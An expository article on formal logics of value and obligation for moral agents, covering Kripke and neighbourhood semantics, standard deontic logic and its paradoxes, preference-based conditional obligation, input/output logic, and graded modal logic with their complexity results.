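# Logics of evaluation and obligation for moral agents

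## What these logics describe and the tools they use

Logics of evaluation and obligation are formal languages with exact rules of inference. They describe how an agent judges situations good or bad, what it ought to do given those judgements, and when it is responsible for the result. They grew out of modal logic, the study of words such as "necessarily" and "possibly", and its branch deontic logic, which deals with "ought" and "may". Philosophers use them to test whether moral principles are consistent with each other, and computer scientists use them to specify how software agents and robots should decide. Emiliano Lorini, a logician at the French research centre CNRS in Toulouse, has developed a long series of connected logics on topics from values to emotions.

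An example from Lorini's *A Logic of Evaluation* (2021) shows some of what such a language has to express. Two mobile robots collect objects in a room where an obstacle blocks the way to the battery charger. Either robot can clear the obstacle or leave the job to the other. Each robot considers it good to keep its own battery charged and good not to exploit the other robot. A robot exploits the other if it lets the other do all the clearing.

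A description of the first robot's choice must include the facts, what the robot knows of them (for instance, that nobody charges until somebody clears the path), and what the robot can choose. It must represent the two values separately, because they can conflict, and include a way to rank outcomes by them. It must also identify the agents involved in each part, since one robot's value concerns what happens to the other. Ordinary propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", can express only the facts.

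*Logics for Games, Emotions and Institutions* (Lorini 2017) arranges these concepts in a chain. An agent has desires, which come from its own needs and pleasures, and moral values, which are states of affairs it considers good on ethical grounds. Together they determine its preferences, which order outcomes from worse to better. The agent has a goal when it prefers some state of affairs to its absence and believes that state possible. Its preferences and beliefs also determine its choices, given a rule of rational choice such as maximising expected utility. Choices bring responsibility, which leads to emotions. An agent feels guilt when it believes itself responsible for violating a moral value, and reproach when it blames somebody else. Emotions in turn influence beliefs and intentions.

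The robots use only part of this chain. A charged battery looks more like a need than an ethical ideal, but the 2021 logic leaves out desires, so it has to represent a charged battery as a value.

In this literature, a "moral agent" is an agent whose preferences depend at least partly on its moral values. In a 2017 article, Lorini places agents between two extremes, the purely hedonistic agent, which tries only to satisfy its desires as fully as possible, and the purely moral agent, which does the same for its values. The designer of an artificial agent sets how much its values count. The definition does not require consciousness, free will or good values, although Lorini adds in 2021 that some of an ethical agent's goals must take other agents and their welfare into account.

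### Worlds, accessibility and modal operators

A possible world is a complete way things could be, at which every formula is true or false. Logicians use possible worlds because truth tables cannot handle modal words such as "necessarily". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* illustrates this with two true sentences, "Dogs are dogs" and "Dogs are pets". Adding "necessarily" to the front of each leaves the first true but makes the second false. The truth value of a sentence therefore does not determine whether it is necessarily true, which depends on whether it is true at other worlds.

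A relational model, or Kripke model, after the philosopher Saul Kripke, has three parts. There is a non-empty set of worlds. There is an accessibility relation R, which links each world to the worlds that matter from its standpoint. And there is a valuation, which gives every atomic sentence a truth value at every world. A modal operator is a symbol put before a formula, in the general case the box □, and it has this truth condition:

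□φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world v such that w R v.

The diamond ◇φ abbreviates ¬□¬φ and is true at w when φ holds at one accessible world or more.

How we read the box depends on how we read R. The online textbook *Logic 2* explains that in the logic of knowledge, a world is accessible when it is compatible with what the agent knows. In the logic of obligation, a world is accessible when it conforms to the requirements in force.

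Suppose the first robot cannot see whether the path to the charger is clear. Let the path be clear at world w₁ and blocked at world w₂. The robot's knowledge relation links each world to itself and to the other, so "the robot knows that the path is clear" is false even at w₁, where the path is clear. The robot does know that it will charge only if the path is clear, because that conditional holds at both worlds. Now suppose there is a requirement to keep the path clear. The obligation relation then links both worlds to w₁ alone, so "the path ought to be clear" is true even at w₂, where the path is blocked.

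### Which axioms suit which operator

The axiom K, named after Kripke, holds for every accessibility relation R. By this axiom, if □(A → B) and □A are true, then □B is true. Adding K to propositional logic, along with the rule that □A is a theorem whenever A is, gives the weakest "normal" modal logic, also called K. Each of the other standard axioms corresponds to a condition on R.

| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on R | Suits |
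|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) | If an implication and its premise both hold under the box, so does its conclusion | None | Knowledge, preference, obligation |
| D | □φ → ◇φ | What is obligatory is permitted | Every world has an accessible world | Knowledge, preference, obligation |
| T | □φ → φ | What an agent knows is true | Every world is accessible from itself | Knowledge, preference |
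| 4 | □φ → □□φ | An agent that knows something knows that it knows it | Whatever is accessible in two steps is accessible in one | Knowledge, preference |
| 5 | ◇φ → □◇φ | An agent that does not know something knows that it does not | Worlds accessible from the same world are accessible from each other | Knowledge |

Logics of knowledge usually adopt all five axioms, a system called S5. R then sorts the worlds into groups, and the agent cannot tell apart the worlds within a group. This is an idealisation. *Completeness and Complexity*, a chapter of the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, gives an example of a person who falls short of it. Fred refuses to consider that his son takes drugs, although the son does. The son is drug-free in every world that Fred considers possible, but the real world is not among them, so axiom T fails. Fred believes that his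 son is drug-free but does not know it. Many logicians therefore model belief by dropping T and keeping D, 4 and 5, a system called KD45. S5 seems a reasonable model of a machine whose information is a fixed set of sensor readings. It fits people less well, because they forget things and overlook their own ignorance.

For preference, R links a world to every world that the agent finds at least as good. Every world is at least as good as itself, which gives T, and "at least as good" is transitive, which gives 4. The system with K, T and 4 is S4. Axiom 5 does not hold for this relation. Suppose the robot satisfies neither of its two values in one world, one of them in a second, and both in a third. The second and third worlds are both at least as good as the first, so axiom 5 would require the second to be at least as good as the third, even though the second satisfies fewer values.

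Obligation, written O φ, cannot satisfy T, because what ought to be the case often isn't. It satisfies the weaker axiom D instead, and the resulting system, KD, is called Standard Deontic Logic. Under D every world has at least one morally acceptable alternative, so no agent is ever obligated both to do something and not to do it. Most deontic logicians accept this, though some philosophers think such conflicts do occur. Axiom 4 is also disputed. On some conceptions "it ought to be that it ought to be that φ" just repeats the "ought", while on others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it means that there ought to be an obligation that nobody yet has.

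### Neighbourhoods, and why values may need them

A drawback of relational models is that every □ operator defined on them is closed under logical consequence. If ψ is true wherever φ is, and φ holds at all accessible worlds, then ψ does too, so □φ implies □ψ. When □ represents knowledge, the agent therefore knows everything that follows from what it knows. For obligation, Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, calls the principle "deontic inheritance" and points out that standard act consequentialists, who judge an act by comparing its outcome with the outcome of not doing it, have to reject it. Several well-known deontic paradoxes also depend on it.

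Lorini argues that the principle fails for values in everyday cases. During the covid-19 outbreak, Mary thinks it good that children return to school with masks and distancing, but she does not think it good that they return regardless of these precautions. So an agent can value φ ∧ ψ without valuing φ. An agent can also value φ and value ψ without valuing φ ∧ ψ. For example, a host values inviting Ann and values inviting Bob, both dear friends, but sees no value in having both at the party because they have just separated badly. Finally, a doctor in intensive care values saving one patient and values saving another, but Lorini holds that she does not also value saving one or the other.

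The doctor would surely rather save one patient than none, but a value in this sense is an item on the list the agent uses to compare worlds, not merely something she would welcome. Adding the consequences of values to that list spoils the comparison. Under Lorini's rule, one world is at least as good as another when it satisfies every value that the other satisfies. Suppose the first robot exploits the second in two worlds, but charges its battery in the first world and is left with a flat battery in the second. The first world is better because it satisfies one value and the second satisfies none. If the list is closed under consequence, "no exploitation or a flat battery" also becomes a value, because "no exploitation" entails it. This new value is true in the second world and false in the first, so each world satisfies a value that the other lacks, and the robot can no longer rank them.

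Neighbourhood semantics, which Dana Scott and Richard Montague invented independently, avoids the problem by doing without the relation. Pacuit (2007), in *Neighborhood Semantics for Modal Logic*, presents the idea as the simplest one available: at each world, list the propositions that count as necessary, or known, or valued. A proposition here is the set of worlds at which some formula is true. A function N assigns to each world w a collection N(w) of such sets, and the truth condition becomes:

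□φ is true at w if and only if the set of worlds at which φ is true is a member of N(w).

The collection contains only what the modeller puts there. Pacuit gives a model with the same structure as the party example. It has two worlds, w and v, where p is true only at w and q only at v. N(w) contains {w} and {v} but not the empty set, so □p and □q are both true at w. But p ∧ q is true at neither world, so □(p ∧ q) is false at w.

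Such cases also occur outside ethics. If □φ means "φ has a probability above two thirds", then □ holds for each of two independent events with probability 3/4, but not for their conjunction, which has probability 9/16.

The modeller can restore the lost principles one at a time by placing conditions on N. If every N(w) contains the intersection of any two of its members, then □φ ∧ □ψ implies □(φ ∧ ψ). If every N(w) contains all supersets of its members, the box is closed under consequence. If every N(w) is closed under supersets and also contains the intersection of all its members, that intersection serves as the set of worlds accessible from w, and the model is equivalent to a relational one. Relational semantics is thus a special case of neighbourhood semantics. A logic can also combine the two, as Lorini's logic of evaluation does by using relations for knowledge and preference and neighbourhoods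 for value.

One closure property holds for any choice of N. If two formulas are true at exactly the same worlds, they pick out the same set, so an agent that values one values the other. Lorini strengthens this property by counting only the worlds that the agent considers possible, so the formulas need to be equivalent only at those worlds. A surgeon who values a patient's survival, and knows that the patient will survive if and only if she amputates a leg, must then count the amputation among her values. Lorini defends the assumption as an ideal for a reasoner with unlimited resources, who immediately infers the new value from the old one and the known equivalence. This addresses the worry about reasoning power, but it hardly explains why an agent should value a grim means to a good end.

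### Proof, truth and the cost of computation

A formula is satisfiable in a class of models if it is true at some world of some model in the class, and valid if it is true at every world of every model in the class. An axiom system is sound for the class if every formula it proves is valid, and complete if it proves every valid formula. The usual proof of completeness builds one very large model whose worlds are maximal consistent sets of formulas, which are consistent sets that would become inconsistent if any other formula were added. The proof then shows that a formula is true at such a world exactly when it belongs to the set. Every consistent formula therefore has a model, and completeness follows. Soundness and completeness together let a logician establish that a formula is valid either by deriving it or by reasoning about worlds, but they don't show that the models represent morality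 correctly.

A designer who writes a robot's values, knowledge and duties as formulas will want to know whether they can all be true at once, which is a satisfiability problem. The same method can test validity, since a formula is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable.

Complexity theory measures how the time or memory needed to solve such a problem grows with the length n of the input. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning at most about nᵏ steps for some fixed k. NP is the class solvable in polynomial time by a machine that may guess, and PSPACE is the class solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. EXPTIME is the class solvable in at most about 2 to the power nᵏ steps, again for some fixed k. Each class contains the ones before it. Most theorists expect each to be strictly larger than the one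 before, and the hierarchy theorems in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* prove that EXPTIME is strictly larger than P. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces efficiently to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

Adding agents and common knowledge to a logic of knowledge makes satisfiability harder to decide. Satisfiability is NP-complete for propositional logic. It remains so for S5 with a single agent because, as Fagin and colleagues prove, a satisfiable formula always has a model with no more worlds than the formula has symbols, and a machine can guess such a model and check it quickly. With two or more agents, who can have knowledge about each other's knowledge, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. Adding common knowledge, where everybody knows something, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on,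 makes it EXPTIME-complete. Lorini gives a short argument that satisfiability for his logic of evaluation is EXPTIME-hard, and he conjectures that it is EXPTIME-complete.

These worst-case figures make it unlikely that any automatic prover will finish quickly on every input, but a prover may still do well on the formulas that designers write. Checking whether a formula of these logics of knowledge holds in a given finite model is much easier and takes only polynomial time.

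## Obligation as what holds in the best possible worlds

Standard deontic logic, the system KD introduced above, goes back to the work of the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright in the early 1950s. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) set out its modern form in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges*. The language adds O to propositional logic, and the accessibility relation R links each world to its ideal alternatives. O φ is true at a world when φ holds in all of that world's ideal alternatives. R must be serial, which means that every world has at least one ideal alternative. This is the condition behind axiom D.

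Permission and prohibition are defined in terms of obligation. P φ stands for ¬O¬φ, so φ is permitted when it holds in at least one ideal alternative. F φ stands for O¬φ, so φ is forbidden when it holds in none of them. The rule of necessitation makes O φ a theorem whenever φ is a theorem.

### Ross's paradox and the worst worlds

Even this small system has theorems that sound wrong. The best-known example comes from the legal philosopher Alf Ross. Let m mean that you mail a letter and b that you burn it.

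1. m → (m ∨ b) is a theorem of propositional logic.
2. By necessitation, O(m → (m ∨ b)) is a theorem.
3. By axiom K, O(m → (m ∨ b)) → (O m → O(m ∨ b)).
4. From steps 2 and 3, O m → O(m ∨ b).

If you ought to mail the letter, it follows that you ought to mail it or burn it. Pigozzi and van der Torre note that the oddity is usually attributed to the English word "or". "You ought to mail it or burn it" suggests that you may choose either, which the formula doesn't imply. If nobody can both mail and burn the letter, O m also entails F b, so burning it is still forbidden. It remains odd that a person who burns the letter fulfils one obligation, O(m ∨ b), by violating another.

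Nair discusses a different objection to the inheritance principle used here, which is that a logic should be neutral between ethical theories and so should not have a theorem that some serious theory denies, even if the theorem is true. He compares this to the objection that predicate logic proves that something exists, when whether anything exists seems to be a question for science. He replies that logic is a very abstract theory of reality and should be judged by the same evidence as ethics. If so, a moral argument against inheritance counts against the logic, but the mere fact that some theory denies inheritance does not.

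Necessitation causes trouble of its own, because it makes every tautology obligatory, including "it rains or it does not rain". Andrew Jones and Ingmar Pörn objected in 1985 that an obligation must be something that can fail. They defined φ as obligatory when it holds in all ideal worlds and fails in at least one sub-ideal world. Glavaničová and Pascucci (2021), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Right*, develop a later variant that uses the worst worlds instead. An ideal situation realises all the moral values of a community and an awful one realises none. In its simplest form the definition reads:

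φ is obligatory if and only if φ holds in every ideal world and in no awful world.

The change from "sub-ideal" to "awful" matters because an obligation to pay debts can't require that debts go unpaid in every sub-ideal world. A village where everybody pays their debts is still sub-ideal if a serial killer lives there. Tautologies are no longer obligatory, since they hold in awful worlds too. Ross's inference also fails, because if somebody burns the letter in an awful world, then "mail or burn" holds there and is not obligatory. Explicit permission is defined similarly, with φ required to hold in some ideal world and fail in some awful one.

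Glavaničová and Pascucci build nine systems on this idea. In the weakest, ideality passes from one formula to another only if the two match a pair on a chosen list of equivalents, which suits an agent with limited reasoning powers. The strongest are normal modal logics. Glavaničová and Pascucci leave open whether the systems are complete for their models, and they concede that the approach does not yet handle obligations that arise from breaches of other obligations, the kind that deontic logicians have worked on most.

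### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963 Roderick Chisholm described a man who ought to go to the assistance of his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot later gave an example with the same structure in which time and agents play no part:

1. There ought to be no dog.
2. If there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign.
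3. If there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign.
4. There is a dog.

Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies only when somebody has violated another. The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the rest. Standard deontic logic has trouble preserving both features. Write d for "there is a dog" and s for "there is a sign". Sentences 1 and 4 become O¬d and d, and the obvious ways to translate the other two go wrong:

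| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(¬d → ¬s) | d → O s | The four formulas are inconsistent |
| O(¬d → ¬s) | O(d → s) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| ¬d → O¬s | d → O s | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |

In the first row, O¬d and O(¬d → ¬s) give O¬s by axiom K, while d and d → O s give O s. Axiom D does not allow both O¬s and O s. In the second row, "if there is a dog, there is a sign" is true at any world without a dog, so O¬d entails O(d → s) by the same inheritance that produced Ross's paradox. O¬d also entails O(d → ¬s), so O(d → s) does not express a requirement specific to signs. In the third row, any conditional that begins "if there is no dog" is true because there is a dog.

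Making both conditionals necessary, as in □(¬d → O¬s) and □(d → O s), ensures consistency and independence. But then, at a world with a dog, both O¬d and O s hold, so every ideal alternative contains a sign and no dog, which violates sentence 2. Another proposal uses two operators, one for primary and one for secondary obligations. It needs a third operator for what to do when somebody violates the secondary obligation, and then a fourth. Other solutions in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* add times, actions or agents. These help with Chisholm's neighbours, where telling and going are separate acts, but not with the dog and the sign, where there is nothing comparable to separate. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) identifies an instance of the same pattern in the GDPR, the European data protection law.

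### Conditional obligation on a ranking

The trouble lies in a relation that sorts worlds only into ideal and not ideal. Sentence 3 compares two situations that both fall short of the ideal. Bengt Hansson and others therefore replaced R, from the late 1960s on, with a ranking: a reflexive and transitive relation "at least as good as" between worlds. They also took a conditional obligation O(φ / ψ), "φ ought to be the case given ψ", as basic:

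O(φ / ψ) is true if and only if φ is true in all the best ψ-worlds.

Plain O φ means O(φ / ⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology, so it concerns the best worlds overall. A further condition guarantees that whenever ψ is possible, there are best ψ-worlds. For the dog example four worlds suffice:

| World | Dog? | Sign? | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | No | No | Best |
| w₂ | No | Yes | Second |
| w₃ | Yes | Yes | Third |
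| w₄ | Yes | No | Worst |

The best world is w₁, which has no dog, so O¬d holds. It is also the best world without a dog, so O(¬s / ¬d) holds. The best world with a dog is w₃, so O(s / d) holds. These obligations are all compatible with there being a dog. They are also independent of one another. Swapping w₃ and w₄ falsifies only O(s / d), and swapping w₁ and w₂ falsifies only O(¬s / ¬d). Moving both dog worlds to the top, with w₃ still above w₄, falsifies only O¬d. The conditional definition in Glavaničová and Pascucci cannot reproduce this result, because it requires the condition ψ to be compatible with ideality, and the presence of a dog is not.

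A drawback of this solution is that O s does not follow even though there is a dog and, given a dog, there ought to be a sign. O s is false because the best world overall has no sign. Pigozzi and van der Torre describe this as a choice between two rules. Factual detachment derives O s from d and O(s / d). Deontic detachment derives O¬s from O¬d and O(¬s / ¬d). A logic with both rules yields a contradiction in this example, and the ranking validates only deontic detachment. A dog owner who wants advice must therefore put the facts into the condition and ask what is obligatory given a dog.

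Even then, the answer includes the strange theorem O(d / d), which means that given a dog, there ought to be a dog. It holds because the best worlds with a dog all contain a dog. Hansson meant the condition to be a fact that nobody can change any more, and on that reading the theorem only restates that fact. The reading fits a murder better than it fits owning a dog, since the owner could still give the dog away.

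Doing without a ranking can give worse results. José Carmo and Andrew Jones have proposed a series of axiom systems in which obligations are sets of worlds attached to contexts, and the worlds are not ranked. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, found an anomaly in the latest system and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. Suppose a student can get A, B, C, D or F. Given A or B, the grade ought to be A; given C or D, it ought to be C. The axioms then imply that given any grade from A to D, it ought to be A or C. Under the axioms, an obligation also carries over to any narrower context where it can still be fulfilled. So given B, C or D, the grade still ought to be A or C, and since A is now ruled out, the student ought to get a C rather than a B.

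The ranking semantics avoids this problem by rejecting the last step, since B is the best of B, C and D. The strongest version of Carmo and Jones's original 1997 system has a worse problem. Kjos-Hanssen proved that each of its models with finitely many worlds contains either no substantive obligations or only one, which is to avoid a single forbidden world.

### Conflicts of obligation

Axiom D and the ranking both rule out conflicts of obligation, since φ and ¬φ cannot both hold in an ideal alternative. Many apparent conflicts can be explained away, because they may set a legal "ought" against a moral one, or one obligation may outweigh the other. Others are harder to explain away, such as when a person owes the same help to each of two identical twins and can help only one.

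Deleting D permits conflicting obligations, but a single conflict then makes everything obligatory, including murder. Suppose Oφ and O¬φ both hold. The remaining axioms entail agglomeration, the principle that two obligations combine into one, so O(φ ∧ ¬φ) holds. Since a contradiction entails everything, everything is obligatory by inheritance. In the model, such a conflict arises only at a world with no ideal alternatives, where "φ holds in every ideal alternative" is true for any φ.

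Avoiding the explosion therefore requires another change to the logic. Giving up agglomeration works but also blocks good arguments. In John Horty's example, Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and he ought not to fight. He surely ought to perform alternative service, but that conclusion depends on combining the two obligations. Other logicians, including Lou Goble, keep agglomeration and restrict inheritance. A third group changes the logic of negation so that a contradiction no longer implies everything. *Swap Kripke models for deontic LFIs* (2025) takes this approach and allows both obligations in Sophie's dilemma to hold.

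Another approach keeps the ranking but changes how obligations depend on it. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, discusses a rule on which O φ is true if there is some φ-world such that φ also holds at every world at least as good. Let the twins be Tom and Tim. The world where the agent helps only Tom and the world where the agent helps only Tim are incomparable, and both are better than any world where the agent helps neither. No other world is at least as good as the first, so "help Tom" is obligatory. The second world makes "help Tim" obligatory in the same way. Helping both is impossible, so no world makes "help both" obligatory, and the conflict does not make everything obligatory. This rule still gives up agglomeration, so Smith's case remains a problem for it.

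### How a change in the ranking changes obligations

So far the ranking has stayed fixed, but laws and commands can change what people ought to do. Van Benthem and Liu, in *Deontic Logic and Preference Change*, treat such events as operations that turn one ranking into another. A radical command to make φ true puts every φ-world above every ¬φ-world and keeps the order within each group. A suggestion to make φ true is weaker and only removes any preference for a ¬φ-world over a φ-world.

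In the dog example, a radical command to put up a sign changes the order to w₂, w₃, w₁, w₄. There still ought to be no dog, but now there ought to be a sign even without a dog. The command also takes priority over the old rule, since a dog with a sign is now better than no dog and no sign. After a suggestion to put up a sign, no world is better than w₁ or w₂, so there is no longer an obligation to have no sign, but there is no obligation to have one either.

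The logic includes recursion laws, which express what holds after a change in terms of what held before it. Suppose φ, ψ and χ are plain factual statements. By the law for radical commands, if φ and χ can be true together, then O(ψ / χ) holds after the command that φ exactly when O(ψ / φ ∧ χ) held before it. If they cannot, O(ψ / χ) keeps its old truth value. Each operator has such a law, so any statement about the effects of commands reduces to a statement about the original ranking. Adding these laws to the complete proof system for the old logic therefore gives a complete proof system for the new one.

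Learning a fact deletes worlds without reordering them. When everybody learns that there is a dog, only w₃ and w₄ remain, and O s becomes true. This gives the factual detachment that the static logic lacked. But O¬d is now false, and the model no longer shows that anyone has done wrong.

Van Benthem and Liu also add a second level, a priority graph, which lists the criteria behind a ranking in order of importance. One of their examples is James Forrester's "gentle murder". The law forbids Smith to murder Jones, but requires that if he does so, he does it gently. With "no murder" first and "if murder, then gently" second, the graph puts worlds without murder at the top, worlds with gentle murder next and worlds with violent murder last. A legislature could reach this ranking by enacting both provisions at once, or by starting with the ban and later issuing a command that ranks gentle murder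 above violent murder.

The second level is needed because the ranking of worlds does not determine which provision should remain after a repeal. Reversing the two provisions in the graph leaves the ranking unchanged, but it changes the effect of deleting the top provision. In the original order, the deletion removes the ban on murder and keeps the rule about gentleness, while in the reversed order it does the opposite.

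### Means to an end

A priority order also appears in Yan and He (2025), in *A logic for instrumental obligation*, which deals with sentences such as "In order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd." A conditional obligation would misrepresent this sentence. In the best worlds where Max is trying to evade arrest, he may well think better of it and give himself up. Yan and He read the sentence as a claim about causes. Their models combine structural equations, which specify how some variables determine others, with a priority order over facts. In order to achieve a goal, an action is obligatory when three conditions hold:

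- the goal is not yet true;
- an intervention that sets the action to "done" makes it true;
- no other intervention that achieves the goal has a better outcome.

In Yan and He's example, John wants to lose weight. Sport and pills would both work, but the pills have side effects, and avoiding side effects has top priority. So John ought to do sport and has no obligation to take the pills. The logic has a sound and complete axiom system, and Yan and He show that it is NP-complete, as hard as satisfiability in propositional logic.

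The third condition compares an action only with other ways to reach the same goal, so the best means to a terrible goal is still an instrumental obligation. This fits Max's sentence, but it means we cannot use this "ought" to decide what he should do. If running and swimming would serve John equally well, the condition also makes each of them obligatory, although it seems more natural to say that he ought to do one or the other.

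### Norms instead of rankings

A rival tradition holds that a logic of obligation should not start from a ranking of worlds. Its main argument is Jørgensen's dilemma. "John, leave the room!" is neither true nor false, so it cannot be a premise or conclusion of an ordinary inference, and it is hard to see how commands could have a logic. The statement that John ought to leave, according to the commands in force, is distinct from the command and can be true or false. But its truth depends on a set of norms, and a ranking of worlds does not contain norms. The problem about repeal also supports this view.

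Input/output logic, due to David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre, represents a norm as a pair (a, x), read "if a, then x is obligatory". The pair has no truth value. A set of norms G works like a machine that takes facts A as input and returns obligations as output. The simplest operation has three steps:

1. Collect everything that follows logically from A.
2. For each norm (a, x) whose condition a is in that collection, output x.
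3. Add everything that follows logically from the outputs.

Stronger operations allow reasoning by cases, or let one norm's output trigger another norm. Whether triggering is acceptable depends on the norms. Makinson gives an acceptable case from a set of instructions to authors: if the text area is 25 by 15 cm, use 12-point type, and if the type is 12-point, set the references in 10-point. An author with that text area should clearly use 10-point references. But suppose John must pay Peter $1000, and Peter must give a receipt if John pays. Triggering would then oblige Peter to give a receipt before John has paid.

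In the dog example, G contains (⊤, ¬d), (¬d, ¬s) and (d, s), and the input is d. The first norm requires ¬d, which contradicts the input, so the logic uses the largest subsets of G whose output is consistent with the input. The only such subset leaves out the first norm. Its output is s, so there ought to be a sign, a conclusion that did not follow from the static ranking.

When norms conflict, there are several such subsets. Under a cautious operator, something is obligatory only if all of them require it, while under a bold operator it is enough that one does. The bold operator therefore makes both sides of a conflict obligatory without making everything obligatory.

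One difficulty for norm-based systems is that the violated ban on dogs disappears from the output, as it did when everybody learned about the dog. Another is that it is unclear when a set of norms is coherent. A code that requires both x and ¬x if a is true causes no contradiction as long as a is false, yet it seems defective. But if the output must always agree with the facts, every violation makes the code incoherent. In Pigozzi and van der Torre's example, "Adam's fall" would then make God's commands incoherent.

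Explicit norms help most with exceptions. In Horty's example, you ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. A ranking of worlds treats eating asparagus with your fingers as a violation of the first rule rather than an exception to it, so the two rules together imply that nobody ought to serve you asparagus. If one of the best worlds contained asparagus, it would also be among the best asparagus worlds, so you would eat with your fingers there, which the first rule excludes.

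Parent (2026) answers Horty with a system in which explicit norms generate the ranking. A world violates a norm only if no more specific norm overrides it there, so eating asparagus with your fingers violates nothing. "Kill gently" does not override "do not kill", because it applies only when somebody has already broken the rule against killing. A second ranking orders worlds by how normal they are, and the logic evaluates each obligation in the most normal worlds that satisfy its condition. As a result, the general rule against eating with your fingers survives, the exception for asparagus holds, and eating asparagus is not forbidden. A rule that requires a napkin on your lap also still applies when asparagus is served. Parent translates the system's obligations faithfully into input/output logic, so at least in this case a ranking and a set of norms yield the same conclusions.

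## Graded modal logic: counting worlds and measuring strength

The obligations described so far are all-or-nothing, but norms differ in importance, and a designer may want a robot to treat some as stronger than others. Logicians use "graded" for two kinds of operator that might help. A counting modality expresses how many accessible worlds satisfy a formula. A degree operator attaches a number to a formula to represent the strength of a belief, a desire or a norm. Ma and van Ditmarsch (2019), in *Dynamic Graded Epistemic Logic*, trace counting modalities to Lou Goble in 1970 and Kit Fine in 1972, and degrees of belief to work by Grove and Spohn in 1988.

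### Counting accessible worlds

Fine (1969), in *For some proposition and so many possible worlds*, called counting modalities "numerical modalizers". There are two basic ones. In the form that Tobies gives them in *PSPACE Reasoning for Graded Modal Logics* (2000), their truth conditions are:

◇ₙφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at more than n worlds accessible from w.

□ₙφ is true at w if and only if φ is false at no more than n worlds accessible from w.

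The formula ◇ₙφ means that φ holds at more than n accessible worlds, and its dual □ₙφ, equivalent to ¬◇ₙ¬φ, means that φ holds at all but at most n of them. Setting n to 0 gives the ordinary diamond and box. For higher n, the operators can express distinctions that ordinary modal logic cannot. Suppose two worlds differ only in that the first has a single accessible world and the second has two exact copies of it. The same ordinary modal formulas are true at both, but ◇₁⊤, which means that there is more than one accessible world, is true only at the second.

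Axiom K fails for □ₙ when n is above 0. A weaker principle replaces it, in which the exceptions add up:

□ₙ(φ → ψ) → (□ₘφ → □ₙ₊ₘψ)

Wherever ψ fails, either φ or φ → ψ fails. Since φ fails in at most m accessible worlds and φ → ψ fails in at most n, ψ fails in at most n + m. By the same reasoning, □ₙφ and □ₘψ together give □ₙ₊ₘ(φ ∧ ψ). An argument with many premises, each with a few exceptions, may therefore guarantee very little about its conclusion.

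This changes what happens when obligations conflict. Suppose we read "φ ought to be the case" as □₁φ, meaning that φ fails in at most one ideal alternative. Then φ and ¬φ can both be obligatory without making everything obligatory, because □₁φ and □₁¬φ together imply only □₂(φ ∧ ¬φ). But this can happen only when there are at most two ideal alternatives, since either φ or ¬φ fails in each one, so the reading offers little as a theory of moral conflict.

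Ma and van Ditmarsch set out the minimal axiom system, which goes back to Fattorosi-Barnaba and de Caro in the 1980s. It uses "at least n" in place of "more than n", and three of its axioms do most of the work:

- If at least n + 1 accessible worlds satisfy φ, then at least n do.
- If φ → ψ holds at every accessible world and at least n of them satisfy φ, then at least n satisfy ψ.
- If no accessible world satisfies both φ and ψ, exactly m satisfy φ and exactly n satisfy ψ, then exactly m + n satisfy φ ∨ ψ.

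The system is sound and complete for all relational models. Ma and van Ditmarsch extend it to models in which one world can count several times, and prove completeness for numbered versions of the axioms D, T, 4 and 5. The numbered version of T, for example, is "if φ is true, then at least n accessible worlds satisfy φ". With n = 2, it is valid only where every world counts at least twice among the worlds accessible from it.

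Testing satisfiability in graded modal logic is PSPACE-complete, so in the worst case counting makes the problem no harder than it is for plain K. A formula can require a million accessible worlds with a number only 20 binary digits long, and a program that stored all those worlds at once would need far more memory than the formula itself takes up. Van der Hoek and de Rijke conjectured in 1995 that the problem is EXPTIME-hard. Tobies refuted the conjecture, on the usual assumption that PSPACE and EXPTIME differ, with an algorithm that reuses the same memory for each accessible world.

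Tobies also found an error in an algorithm that van der Hoek and de Rijke had published. His counterexample is the formula ◇₂p ∧ □₁q ∧ □₁¬q. The first part requires at least three accessible worlds. The second allows at most one without q and the third at most one with q, so there can be at most two, and the formula is unsatisfiable. The algorithm creates three worlds with p but never determines whether q holds in them, so it finds no contradiction and returns "satisfiable". A later paper, *PSPACE Bounds for Rank-1 Modal Logics* (2007), confirmed Tobies's bound with a different algorithm and proved the same bound for majority logic, whose operator means "in more than half of the accessible worlds".

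Counting is most useful when the worlds stand for separate things worth counting. Tobies, for example, defines a stressed person as one with at least three urgent assignments, where the "accessible worlds" are the assignments. In Ma and van Ditmarsch's example, the worlds are an agent's three sources of information, all of which support p and two of which support q. Ordinary epistemic logic can express that the agent is sure of p, but not that it has more confidence in q than in ¬q. Counting makes this comparison expressible, because two worlds support q and only one supports ¬q.

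That comparison works because we know there are three sources. If their number is unknown, no single formula with counting modalities expresses "at least as many worlds satisfy q as satisfy ¬q". *Interleaving Logic and Counting* (2025) studies a separate operator that makes such comparisons but cannot express "at least n". Researchers now also use counting modalities to analyse what graph neural networks can compute, as *Invariance and Expressiveness* (2026) mentions.

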